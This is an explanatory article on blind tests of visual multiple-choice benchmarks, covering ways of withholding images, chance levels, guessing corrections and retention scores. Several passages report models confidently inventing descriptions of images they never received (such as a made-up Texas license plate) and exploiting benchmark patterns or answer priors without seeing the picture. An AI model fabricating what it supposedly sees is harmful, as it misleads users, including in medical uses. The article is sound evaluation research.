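# Blind tests of visual multiple-choice benchmarks: measuring what models answer without the image

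## Visual multiple-choice questions and the blind test

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers measure how well these models handle images with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many visual benchmarks are multiple-choice. A blind test runs such a benchmark with the image removed or replaced by a blank one, so the model has only the question and answer options to work from.

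Blind scores are often far above chance. In *MMGist* (2026), language models given only the text of AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, answered 66.7% correctly. Researchers have run blind tests for about as long as large visual question datasets have existed. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) published question-only results in *VQA* along with their 760,000 questions about photographs and cartoon scenes.

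### A test item and its score

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays, which has a typical format. Each item has an image, a question, four answer options and an answer key, which is the position of the correct option. (There is also a written explanation, which does not affect accuracy.) In one sample item, the correct option is mild scarring at the base of the left lung. Three of the models that Pal and colleagues tested chose distractors (wrong options), either pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, or consolidation, which is fluid-filled lung tissue.

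The model is instructed to finish with the letter of one option in a set format. A program extracts the letter and compares it with the key, scoring the item 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Some benchmarks score differently. For example, Agrawal and colleagues offered 18 options per question and gave credit according to how many of ten people had given the same answer, with full marks for three or more.

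Pal and colleagues chose multiple choice partly because medical board exams use it and partly because it gives objective, repeatable scores. The drawback is that the prompt always contains the correct answer, and the model only has to tell it from the distractors. The source of the distractors therefore matters a lot. For ReXVQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote questions and options from radiologists' written reports, without the X-rays. For VQA, Agrawal and colleagues asked three people to answer each question without seeing the picture and used their guesses as distractors, so that common sense alone would not single out the right answer.

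### How the model receives the image

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. It computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. To make a VLM, developers usually take a language model already trained on text, called the backbone language model, and add parts that turn a picture into vectors of the same length as the token vectors.

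The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes three modules. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors. A small network, the merger, compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one "visual token" in the format the backbone uses. The backbone, a language model, then processes these tokens along with the text. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging neighboring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens, which go into the prompt beside the words. In the Qwen 2.5 VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors sit in the language model's context like the vectors for any other tokens.

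This makes a blind test possible. If the tester leaves out the picture, Gemma's sequence is 256 vectors shorter, but the rest is ordinary text like that on which the backbone was first trained, and the model still produces an answer. If the tester substitutes a plain gray rectangle, the encoder still produces 256 vectors, but they contain nothing relevant to the question.

The model also keeps its language ability when the image is removed. The Qwen team mixed text-only data into the training on images to preserve this ability, and reported that their largest Qwen3-VL model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. A blind test therefore gives a strong language model multiple-choice questions without their images.

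In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about non-existent images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time, although it would have been sensible to ask for it. When asked about a license plate, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the number "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas.

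### Getting the answer from the text

Take an invented item. The image is a photograph, which the model does not receive, and the text reads:

Which animals are pulling the sledge across the sea ice in this photograph from northern Greenland?

- A. A camel
- B. A horse
- C. Huskies
- D. A dolphin

The answer is C, and general knowledge is enough to find it, because the fact that dogs pull sledges in Greenland is common in the text that language models train on. The wording also gives a clue, since "animals are" calls for a plural and only C is plural. Elimination raises the chance of a correct guess from a quarter to a half, because camels and dolphins do not pull sledges over sea ice, which leaves only the horse and the huskies.

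A text-only shortcut is any way to reach the right answer using the question and options but not the image. Real benchmarks contain many of them. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that "How tall is the refrigerator?" hardly needs a picture, because a language model has learned the usual dimensions of appliances in training. One question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark with free-form answers, asks what process created a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and what visible evidence supports the answer. A blind model answered that it was a flash flood or a debris flow, and gave torn-away banks and uprooted trees as the evidence.

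Some shortcuts are not visible in a single question. One is an answer prior, which exists when some answers to a given kind of question are correct more often than others. Brown and colleagues found that "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark about videos of indoor scenes, so a model can do well on them by always answering "2". Another is leakage, which occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions and their answers. If the sledge question and its answer had been on a public website, a model might answer C from memory.

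If the question were instead "What color is the lead dog's harness?", with four colors as the options, a model without the image could not work out the answer from knowledge, wording or elimination. An answer prior could still help if the people who wrote the benchmark made red the correct answer more often than other colors.

### Chance level, blind accuracy and the gap

Chance level is the accuracy expected from picking options at random. For a question with *k* options it is 1/*k*, and for a whole benchmark it is the mean of 1/*k* over the questions. That is 25% if every question has four options, and 37.5% if half have four and half have two. Corrections for guessing start from this number, and a blind score is hard to interpret without it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 49% to 60% of 960 questions correctly without the image. Those scores would be close to or slightly above chance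 if every question had two options, but about 2 to 2.4 times chance if every question had four.

Blind accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the image, and sighted accuracy is the share it answers correctly with the image. The vision-blind gap is sighted accuracy minus blind accuracy, in percentage points. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 1,730 questions from 30 academic subjects. The model answered 81.0% of the questions correctly with the images. It answered 772, or 44.6%, correctly without them and with no hint in the prompt that anything was missing. The gap is 36.4 points, and blind accuracy is 19.6 points above the chance level of 25%.

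Asadi and colleagues stress that blind accuracy was larger than the gap for every model and benchmark they tried. That comparison somewhat understates what the images contribute, because random guessing alone accounts for 25 of the 44.6 points of blind accuracy on MMMU-Pro. The other 19.6 points are still surprising, because Yue, Zheng and colleagues, in *MMMU-Pro*, built the benchmark from an older one, MMMU, and began by removing questions that text-only models could answer.

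### Claims that rest on these scores

Companies cite visual benchmarks as evidence of how well their models understand images. In Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google called its new model the best in the world for multimodal understanding and cited its score of 81% on MMMU-Pro. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch page for that model family, lists an MMMU-Pro score of 83% first under the heading "Multimodal". The top score on Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page is now 89%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

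None of these figures shows how many points a model earned from the picture and how many from the text. Wrong answer keys and option positions that reward guessing also affect reported accuracy without being visible in it, according to *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026). *DatBench* (2026) uses the term "blind solvability" for questions that models can answer without the image, and raises the concern that these questions distort rankings by rewarding the model with the stronger language backbone, regardless of how good its vision is.

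In medicine, researchers have used the same kind of score to claim that models outperform doctors. Pal and colleagues compared MedGemma, a medical VLM from Google, with three radiology residents on 200 ReXVQA cases. MedGemma scored 83.84% and the best resident 77.27%, which they described as the first time that AI had consistently exceeded expert human evaluation in reading chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on 100,000 ReXVQA questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading VLM in their comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since a model can outscore radiologists on this benchmark without seeing the X-rays, doing so is weak evidence of skill at reading them, though MedGemma may still have used the X-rays it was given.

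Comparisons between generations of models have the same problem. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of specialist medical questions with images, GPT-5 gained 29% on reasoning and 26% on understanding over the older GPT-4o. It takes the size of these gains as evidence that GPT-5 combines visual and textual cues better. That may be right, but Asadi and colleagues found that the closely related GPT-5.1, which scored 65.5% on the benchmark with images, answered 877 of its 2,000 questions (43.9%) correctly without them. Better medical knowledge alone would also have raised GPT-5's score, and blind scores for both generations would be needed to tell how much of the gain came from it.

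### Needing the image and using it

Whether a benchmark needs the image is one question, and whether a model uses the image is another.

A benchmark needs the image if models cannot answer its questions from the text alone. This is a property of the questions and options, and a blind test measures it fairly directly. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish visual benchmark, includes a run without images for this purpose. Such a run is a partial-input baseline, a test in which the model gets only part of each item. The Polish study also includes a run that gives the model the image and options but not the question.

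A model uses the image if the picture's content affects its answers. The sledge question can be answered without its photograph, but a model that receives the photograph may well answer from the dogs in it. A blind run cannot rule this out because it withholds the picture. Asadi and colleagues, whose results are among the harshest, say they do not claim that models never use images.

Humanity's Sixth Sense requires its images, since a blind model passed only 4 of its 522 tasks on all three attempts. But a model that sees the image can still misread it. On a question about which side of a player the puck passed, the sighted model was wrong all three times, while the blind model happened to be right.

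Models can also rely on an image to different degrees. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Accuracy fell to near chance without the image, so the models were using it, but they did not seem to need much of it. When the researchers randomly deleted three quarters of the visual tokens, two of the models lost only about 3% of their accuracy.

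## Ways of withholding the image

A tester can leave the picture out of the prompt, replace it with a blank canvas or random pixels, set its vectors to zero, or run the backbone language model by itself. Papers call all of these "blind" or "no image" runs, but they can give quite different results. The labels are also unreliable. For example, Lan and colleagues gave the models a dummy black picture in the "no image" run of their POPE tests. The wording of the prompt matters too, including whether the tester tells the model that the picture is missing.

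### No image at all

One method is to give the model the question and options as text, with nothing in place of the image. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) call this the cleanest probe of what a VLM knows from language alone. They asked 12 open VLMs to estimate the sizes of objects in photographs, then repeated the questions without the photographs.

Sending only the text does not work for every model. One of the 12, Molmo-7B-D, returned an empty reply to every text-only question, so Meivar and colleagues gave it a gray image instead. *HumanVQA* also used both methods, giving only the question and options to models that accept plain text and adding a mid-gray image for models that require one. Its blind scores, which range from 49% to 60%, therefore combine results from two different tests. This did little harm because all the scores were fairly close to 50%,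 the chance level for two-option questions. If blind scores were further above chance, it would be hard to tell whether a difference between two models came from the models or from the method.

Removing the picture also changes the format of the input. VLMs train largely on prompts that contain pictures, and some handle plain text badly. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open VLM, on 2,017 science questions with pictures. It answered 54.5% correctly with the pictures and 48.6% without them. They also trained a small add-on, using 2,000 text-only exam questions, to predict vectors for the image slots from the text alone. With this add-on, and no change to LLaVA itself, the model answered 56.8% correctly without pictures, more than it had with them. Part of the gain may come from practice with multiple-choice exams, but the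 plain text-only run still understated how well LLaVA could do from the text.

### A gray, black or white canvas

A blank canvas keeps the input in its usual format, because the encoder still produces visual tokens. Meivar and colleagues used a mid-gray canvas (127 on the 0–255 scale), while *To See or To Please* (2026) uses a black picture the same size as the original. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put a black picture in every image slot, since some of their questions come with several pictures.

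The drawback is that a blank canvas is still a picture. If the question is whether a photograph was taken at night, a black canvas favors "yes". The mere presence of a picture can also change a model's answer, whatever the picture shows. The clearest example comes from vehicle control, not question answering. de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, showed VLMs overhead frames from a driving simulator and asked them to choose an action, such as slowing down or moving left. They then changed only the image and counted how often each model repeated its original choice:

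| Model | Same frame again | Gray canvas | Random noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM | – | 90% | – | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 88% | 22% | 9% | 22% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 21% | 23% | 19% | 17% |

SmolVLM, a small open model, repeated its original choice on 90% of frames when a gray canvas replaced the image, but on only 10% when there was no image. The gray canvas test alone would suggest that the image hardly matters, while removing the image would suggest that it matters a great deal. Together, the results suggest that SmolVLM's choice depends on whether there is an image but hardly at all on what it shows. In a separate set of 100 queries, a single action made up 89% of its choices, so much of the agreement under gray probably comes from a tendency to choose the same action.

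Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose to stop on all 144 frames, whether the image was replaced with a gray canvas, replaced with noise or removed. It did use real frames, typically stopping when the vehicle ahead was about 5 meters away and slowing down when the gap was about 27 meters. Cosmos3 slowed down for the gray canvas and stopped for noise. Whether the methods are interchangeable therefore depends on the model, and a tester can only find out by trying them. These figures are rates of agreement, not accuracy, and the differences on a multiple-choice benchmark might be smaller.

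A blank canvas can also change how readily a model refuses requests. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a white canvas to text requests that never mentioned an image. This clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of 22 model configurations, making ten stricter and seven looser. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect, with a correlation of 0.97 across the configurations, so a blank canvas is not a neutral input.

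### Random noise

Noise also keeps the format but fills the picture with random pixels. *To See or To Please* uses it to check its black-canvas results, on the grounds that noise has natural low-level statistics. That is doubtful, because neighboring pixels tend to resemble each other in a real photograph but are independent in this kind of noise. Noise may be further from a VLM's training data than a blank canvas.

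Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to yes/no questions about objects, and how often models chose it depended on what replaced the original image. Google's Gemma 3 12B never chose "unknown" when given a black picture, but chose it 78% of the time when given a photograph blended with 75% noise. Qwen3-VL-32B went from 0% to 81%, while InternVL3-8B dropped from 11% with the black picture to 1% with noise. The comparison is imperfect because the noisy pictures still contained a quarter of the original signal, but it shows that how often a model answers "unknown" is a poor guide to how much it can see.

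*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) runs each question with four fillers in place of the image (a black picture, a white picture, noise and a null input) and takes the most common answer. The resulting score depends less on any one filler, but it doesn't show when different fillers lead to different answers.

### All-zero vectors in the image slots

Testers with access to a model's internals can bypass the vision encoder and put zeros where the image's vectors would go. *HNC* (2026) uses a block of zeros the same size as the image features and leaves the text unchanged. This removes all visual content, whereas the encoder turns a gray canvas into nonzero vectors that still carry the information that the picture is gray. But real pictures do not produce all zeros, so the model gets an input unlike those it was trained on. The method is also impractical for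 closed models, because users can normally send them only text and image files.

Kim and colleagues tried several such fillers in LLaVA (zeros, the vectors for a space or a line break, random vectors, and plain black or white pictures) on text-only questions. Most of the fillers hardly improved on plain text, and some lowered both accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The questions had never had images, so the fillers themselves must have caused the harm. A low score with zeros in the image slots could therefore mean that the zeros disrupted the model, not that the questions need their images.

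### The backbone language model alone

Another option is to drop the VLM and give the text to its backbone. This shows how well a model with no visual training can answer from the text. It is not a reliable estimate of the VLM's blind accuracy, because visual training can change how a model handles text. Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA scored 39.8% on text-only exam questions, while its backbone, Vicuna, scored 53.9%. The difference was much smaller for a newer pair, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B scoring 81.0% and the text-only Qwen2.5-7B scoring 83.4%.

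A tester can also use an unrelated language model, usually a stronger one. Meivar and colleagues gave their size questions to ChatGPT 5.5 without the photographs. On 331 questions about objects in cluttered everyday scenes, it came within 10% of the true size 36.9% of the time. With the photographs, the best open VLMs reached 30.8% and a person reached 39.3%. A model that knows the usual sizes of things can evidently answer many of these questions without seeing the objects. ChatGPT 5.5 may know more about sizes than the VLMs do, so the result does not show that they ignored the photographs. The best open VLM scored lower than ChatGPT 5.5 when neither had the photographs.

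### Silent omission and told-to-guess

In silent omission, the tester removes the image and leaves the prompt unchanged. In a told-to-guess run, the tester also tells the model that the image is missing and asks for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared the two methods by running GPT-5.1 on MedXpertQA-MM, MMMU-Pro and MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images.

Their silent prompts were not neutral. In the one for MMMU-Pro, they still told the model to answer "based on the provided image(s)", named the dataset and required exactly one answer. For the told-to-guess run, they added two sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the question. The first was "However, the image has been removed for this question." The second was an instruction to "Take your best guess based on your knowledge" and to "write your reason for the chosen answer."

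GPT-5.1's accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt told it to guess than when the image was omitted silently. On MMMU-Pro, silent omission gave the higher score in 23 of the 30 subjects and telling the model to guess did so in 5, with 2 ties. If the added wording made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries. On the two biomedical benchmarks, silent omission gave higher or similar scores in every question category.

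Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has two modes of answering. In what they call guess-mode, it works cautiously from the obvious clues in the text. In mirage-mode, it behaves as though the picture were there, makes up a description of it, and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when guessing. They also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which suggests that models have learned something about how these datasets are put together. But both prompts they gave GPT-5.1 named the dataset, so the name alone cannot explain why the results of the two prompts differed.

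There are simpler explanations than a separate mode. A model told that the image is missing may become more cautious and decline to answer more often, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The phrase "based on your knowledge" may steer it toward facts and away from clues in the wording of the options, even though using those clues raises its score. Asking for a reason may change how long it thinks or how it formats its answer. The combined prompt also contradicts itself, since it refers to a provided image and then says that there isn't one.

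The added wording changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show which of these explanations is correct. Adding the pieces one at a time would help, as would asking for a reason in the silent run. Counting refusals in both runs would test the caution explanation directly. The comparison also covers only one model. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism and that their account is an inference.

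Whichever explanation is right, a benchmark developer who tells a model to guess when checking for blind-solvable questions will probably miss some that the same model answers correctly without that instruction.

Prompts can also affect these tests in less predictable ways. De Curtò and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-72B that earlier controllers had failed by choosing the same action on every frame, and that different images must lead to different actions. With this prompt, the share of its most common action rose from 37% to 93%.

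### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

A multiple-choice prompt that demands an answer gives a model little opportunity to point out that the picture is missing. To measure how often models do so when they are free to, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, the source of the license-plate example. It has 200 open-ended questions about non-existent images, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to floor plans. The researchers sent each question as plain text with no other instructions, except that they added the sentence "Answer based on the image." to a few questions that made sense without a picture, such as what phase the moon is in.

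GPT-5 then classified each reply by whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate, the share of replies that did neither, averaged more than 60% with the bare questions. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models reached 90% to 100%. Adding a line that said the message had one attachment also raised the rate sharply. Models mentioned the missing image more often in consumer chat apps than the same models did through the API, the interface that programs use, but the attachment line removed most of that difference. Benchmark runs normally use the API and often include an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, so they combine two conditions in which models are less likely to mention a missing image.

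The made-up details varied by model. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate is a limited measure. It does not measure accuracy, since a question about a non-existent picture has no right answer. It also counts any reply that GPT-5 does not flag, including a one-word answer that describes nothing. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested.

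Ahmed and colleagues used a more careful method. They gave their judge a caption of the picture the model had actually received, and checked its verdicts against 420 human labels. Ten open VLMs, as released, still gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of questions that came with a black or mismatched picture.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained these models to decline when the picture was blank or wrong, and the models stopped giving unsupported answers to black pictures. In a blind test with a black canvas, a model with this training would score close to zero, even on questions it could answer from the text. Blind accuracy therefore depends partly on whether a model has learned to decline, so a low score does not always mean that a benchmark needs its images.

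### A protocol for blind tests

No single run can separate all these effects, but four inexpensive ones cover most of them:

- The benchmark with its images, at least twice, to measure how much the model's answers vary by themselves.
- No image, with the prompt unchanged (silent omission). This gives the main blind score.
- No image, with a prompt that says so and asks for a best guess.
- A blank canvas of the same size as the original image, with the prompt unchanged. If one model in a comparison cannot run without an image, every model should get this run.

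The repeated run matters because some models are very inconsistent. Kimi-K3 changed its action on 79% of frames when de Curtò and colleagues showed it the same frame again. It changed its action on 77% when they showed it a gray canvas, so the gray canvas result alone isn't evidence that it relies strongly on the image.

Replacing the image with noise or zero vectors is an optional check. Running the VLM's language backbone or another strong language model is worthwhile if the aim is to judge the benchmark rather than a particular VLM.

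Testers should report the full prompt, including any mention of an image, an attachment or the benchmark's name. They should also report what each model received in place of the image, which version of the model they used, and whether they ran the test through an API or a chat app.

Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, should be the same with and without images. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high effort with images and at medium effort without them, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned in endless loops when it had no image. They found no significant difference between the two settings on the datasets they checked, but such a mismatch makes the vision-blind gap harder to interpret.

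The limit on output length also needs care. In a preliminary test, Ahmed and colleagues allowed GPT-5.5 only 128 tokens per reply. The model returned nothing for 78.9% of questions asked without the image and 38.4% of those asked with it, probably because it often used up the limit on reasoning before answering. De Curtò and colleagues had the same problem with Kimi-K3, which lost 60% of its replies under a limit of 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and a structured answer format, it lost 0.7%.

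Testers should count answers, refusals, empty replies and unreadable replies separately. One model in the driving tests gave an unreadable reply to 54 of 144 gray frames but to 1 of 144 real ones. Counting those replies as decisions made the gray frames seem to have a strong effect, but there was none among the readable replies.

Saving every reply, not just the totals, is also useful. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a reply alone doesn't show whether a model that received the image relied on it. The paper compares the model's replies to the same question with and without the image, which requires saving both.

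## Chance level, guessing and summary scores

Similar blind scores can mean different things when chance levels differ. Without the images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM, correctly answered 40.9% of the questions in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and 39.4% of the multiple-choice questions in MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives chance levels of 37.7% for BLINK, where many questions have fewer than four options, and 26.0% for MathVerse. The model therefore scored about 3 points above chance on BLINK and 13 points above chance on MathVerse.

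### Chance level and stronger floors

If some answer letters are correct more often than others, a model can beat the chance level (the mean of 1/*k*, where *k* is a question's number of options) without reading the questions. For example, if C is correct for 310 of 1,000 four-option questions, a program that always outputs C scores 31%, 6 points above the chance level of 25%.

A program that knows the type of question can do better. Suppose half of the questions ask for a count and half ask for a color. B is correct for 200 of the counting questions, and C for 190 of the color questions. Choosing B for counts and C for colors gives 390 correct answers, or 39%. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar floor called "frequent choice", which takes the most frequent option within each category of question. Testers can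 apply the same rule to the text of the answers instead of their letters, for example by choosing "2" for counting questions.

In blind runs by Lan and colleagues, several VLMs answered "no" to all 300 yes/no questions. They scored exactly 50% because "no" was the right answer to half the questions. If "no" had been right for 60%, the models would have scored 60%, and comparing that score with the uniform chance level of 50% would have been misleading.

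In small categories, always choosing the most common letter can beat chance even when the answer key is randomly ordered. With 20 four-option questions, that letter is correct for about 7 on average, compared with 5 for random guessing, because the letters rarely come out even. Testers should therefore find the most common answers in one set of questions and score them on another.

### Requiring a correct answer in every rotation

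*MMBench* (2023) reduces the effect of guessing by changing the scoring rule. The tester gives the model each question once per option, shifting the options by one place each time, and the model gets credit only if it is right every time. For random guesses on a four-option question, the chance of success falls from 25% to (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%. A model that always picks B scores zero, because the correct option is in that position in only one of the four passes. The tester can stop at the first error, which limits the extra computation. A random guesser needs only about 1.3 passes per question on average.

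The 0.4% figure holds only if the four guesses are independent, and a model that chooses by content may pick the same option wherever it appears. If it always picks the longest option, and the longest option is correct for a quarter of the questions, it still scores 25% under rotation. Rotation removes the effect of position preference and much of the luck, but a model can still use shortcuts in the wording of the options.

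The chance of guessing correctly also depends on the number of real options. *PEARL* (2026), a video benchmark, adds "None" entries to questions with fewer than four options, then tests each question with the correct answer in each of the four positions. If a model ignores the "None" entries and guesses on a two-option question, it has a (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, chance of being right in all four positions. This is 16 times the chance for a question with four real options.

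*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) turns each five-option question into five yes/no questions, one per option, and gives credit only if all five answers are right. Random guessing then has a 1 in 32 chance of earning credit. Together with similar changes to the paper's other tests, this cut the average chance level from 22.47% to 2.89%.

The all-rotations rule isn't always worth using. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that it ranked models in broadly the same order as ordinary scoring. The paper recommends ordinary scoring for comparing models because it takes much less computation. In a blind test, though, the tester usually wants to know how many correct answers came from the text, which a ranking doesn't show.

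### Correction for guessing

Testers can also keep the ordinary score and estimate how much of it is luck. Examiners have done this with human test-takers for about a century. Kanzow and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace the simplest rule to McCall, who in 1920 subtracted wrong answers from right ones on two-option questions. They credit the general version to Holzinger in 1924. For *R* right answers, *W* wrong answers and *k* options, it is:

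score = *R* − *W*/(*k* − 1)

Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, explains the reasoning, which assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random among all the options. With four options, random guessing produces one right answer for every three wrong ones. Three wrong answers therefore suggest one lucky right answer, so the examiner takes off a point.

The same assumption gives a formula for blind accuracy. Let *K* be the share of questions that the model knows from the text and *a* its accuracy. The model gets all of the known questions right, plus 1/*k* of the rest:

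*a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)/*k*

Solving for *K* gives:

*K* = (*a* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*)

Suppose a model scores 46% blind on four-option questions. Then *K* is (0.46 − 0.25)/0.75, or 28%. The model guesses on the other 72% of questions and gets a quarter of them right, which adds 18 points. So about 39% of its correct answers (18 out of 46) are lucky guesses. If the model answers every question, Holzinger's score divided by the number of questions gives the same 28%.

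When a benchmark's questions have different numbers of options, testers can add up each question's chance level, which is 1/*k* for a question with *k* options. *GT-VLM* (2026) describes how SITE, a benchmark of image and video questions, does this. Its script subtracts the sum of 1/*k* from the number of correct answers, then divides by the number of questions minus that sum. The GT-VLM model answered 5,135 of 8,068 questions correctly (63.6%), and its corrected score was 48.2%.

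### Where the know-or-guess assumption fails

Psychometricians have long doubted the assumption behind these formulas. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible". Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, had already listed partial knowledge, elimination of wrong options and position preferences among the things that weaken it. All three occur in blind tests.

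Eliminating wrong options is probably the most important factor. Frary gives the example of someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option in each. Guessing among the other three gives 5 right and 10 wrong answers on average. The corrected score is 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7, as if the person knew one or two of the answers.

Similarly, the 46% score does not show that the model could determine 28% of the answers. It would get the same score if it could determine none of them but could rule out two wrong options on 84% of the questions. *K* is therefore a poor estimate of how many questions a benchmark developer would have to remove. In both cases, though, the 21 points above chance come from the text.

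*MMBench* notes that VLMs may favor a particular option letter. This preference can distort *K* when the answer key is uneven. Suppose a model knows 28% of the answers and picks B for everything else, and B is correct for 30% of those other questions. Its accuracy is then 49.6%, and the formula gives a *K* of about 33% instead of 28%. Replacing 1/*k* with the score from always choosing the most common letter would reduce this error.

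Wrong beliefs have the opposite effect. Frary points out that misinformed people may rule out the correct option and then do worse than chance. A blind model may do the same if the distractors are the answers most people would guess without the picture, as in VQA. It may then get fewer than 1/*k* of the unknown questions right, and *K* will be too low.

The correction also applies only to totals, and can't identify which answers were lucky. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), which found that models could answer over 15% of items in existing benchmarks without an image, tries to do this using the probabilities a model gives to the options. It labels a correct blind answer "Chance Success" if no option has a probability of 65% or more. That threshold is high, because a model that gives the correct option 60% and splits the rest among three others clearly has some information from the text, but its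 answer would count as luck.

### The gap, the raw ratio and corrected retention

Papers usually combine blind and sighted accuracy into a single number. The simplest is the vision-blind gap, sighted accuracy minus blind accuracy, which Chen and colleagues call "multi-modal gain". Subtracting chance from both accuracies leaves the gap unchanged, but the number of options still affects its size. If the image raises the share of questions a model knows the answer to by 40 percentage points, the know-or-guess formula gives a gap of 20 points with two options and 30 points with four. Gaps on different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

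Asadi and colleagues divide blind accuracy by sighted accuracy to get a "mirage score", which they describe as the share of accuracy that models retain without images. The frontier models they tested averaged 70–80% across six benchmarks.

Lucky guesses inflate the mirage score because they count as retained accuracy. A model that scores 25% blind and 50% sighted on four-option questions gets a mirage score of 50%, even though its blind score is no better than random guessing. On yes/no questions, a model with 80% sighted accuracy would get a mirage score of 62.5% by guessing at random in the blind run. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues used, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans.

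Chance-corrected retention subtracts the chance level *c* from both accuracies before dividing:

retention = (blind accuracy − *c*)/(sighted accuracy − *c*)

For the model that scores 25% blind and 50% sighted, this is zero. If the know-or-guess assumption holds, retention is the share of questions known without the image divided by the share known with it. The table applies all three measures to the MMMU-Pro results from Asadi and colleagues, with chance at 25%:

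| Model | Blind | Sighted | Gap (points) | Mirage score | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 | 55% | 35% |

The correction lowers the figures by 16 to 20 points and leaves the order of the models unchanged. But it affects one of the main claims in *Mirage*, that blind accuracy was always larger than the gap, which is equivalent to every mirage score being above 50%. After the correction, only Gemini 2.5 Pro has a mirage score above 50% on MMMU-Pro.

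The correction can also change how benchmarks compare. Ye and colleagues calculated both ratios for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before their experiments on training VLMs with and without images:

| Benchmark (multiple choice) | Blind | Sighted | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 40.9% | 49.3% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 39.4% | 46.5% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
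| MMVP | 50.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 26.1% | 55.4% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK and MathVerse have nearly the same raw ratio and similar gaps of 8.4 and 7.1 points. But without the images, the model kept about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy on MathVerse and only about a quarter on BLINK. MMVP, where every question has two options, has a high raw ratio with no sign of text-only knowledge.

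One weakness of corrected retention is that it depends on choosing the right chance level, which is not always obvious. HallusionBench has yes/no questions, but a tester could treat them as free-form questions, for which Ye and colleagues set chance at zero. Retention is 0.79 with chance at zero and −0.26 with chance at 50%. The second figure makes more sense if the prompt asks for yes or no, since random guessing would then score 50%.

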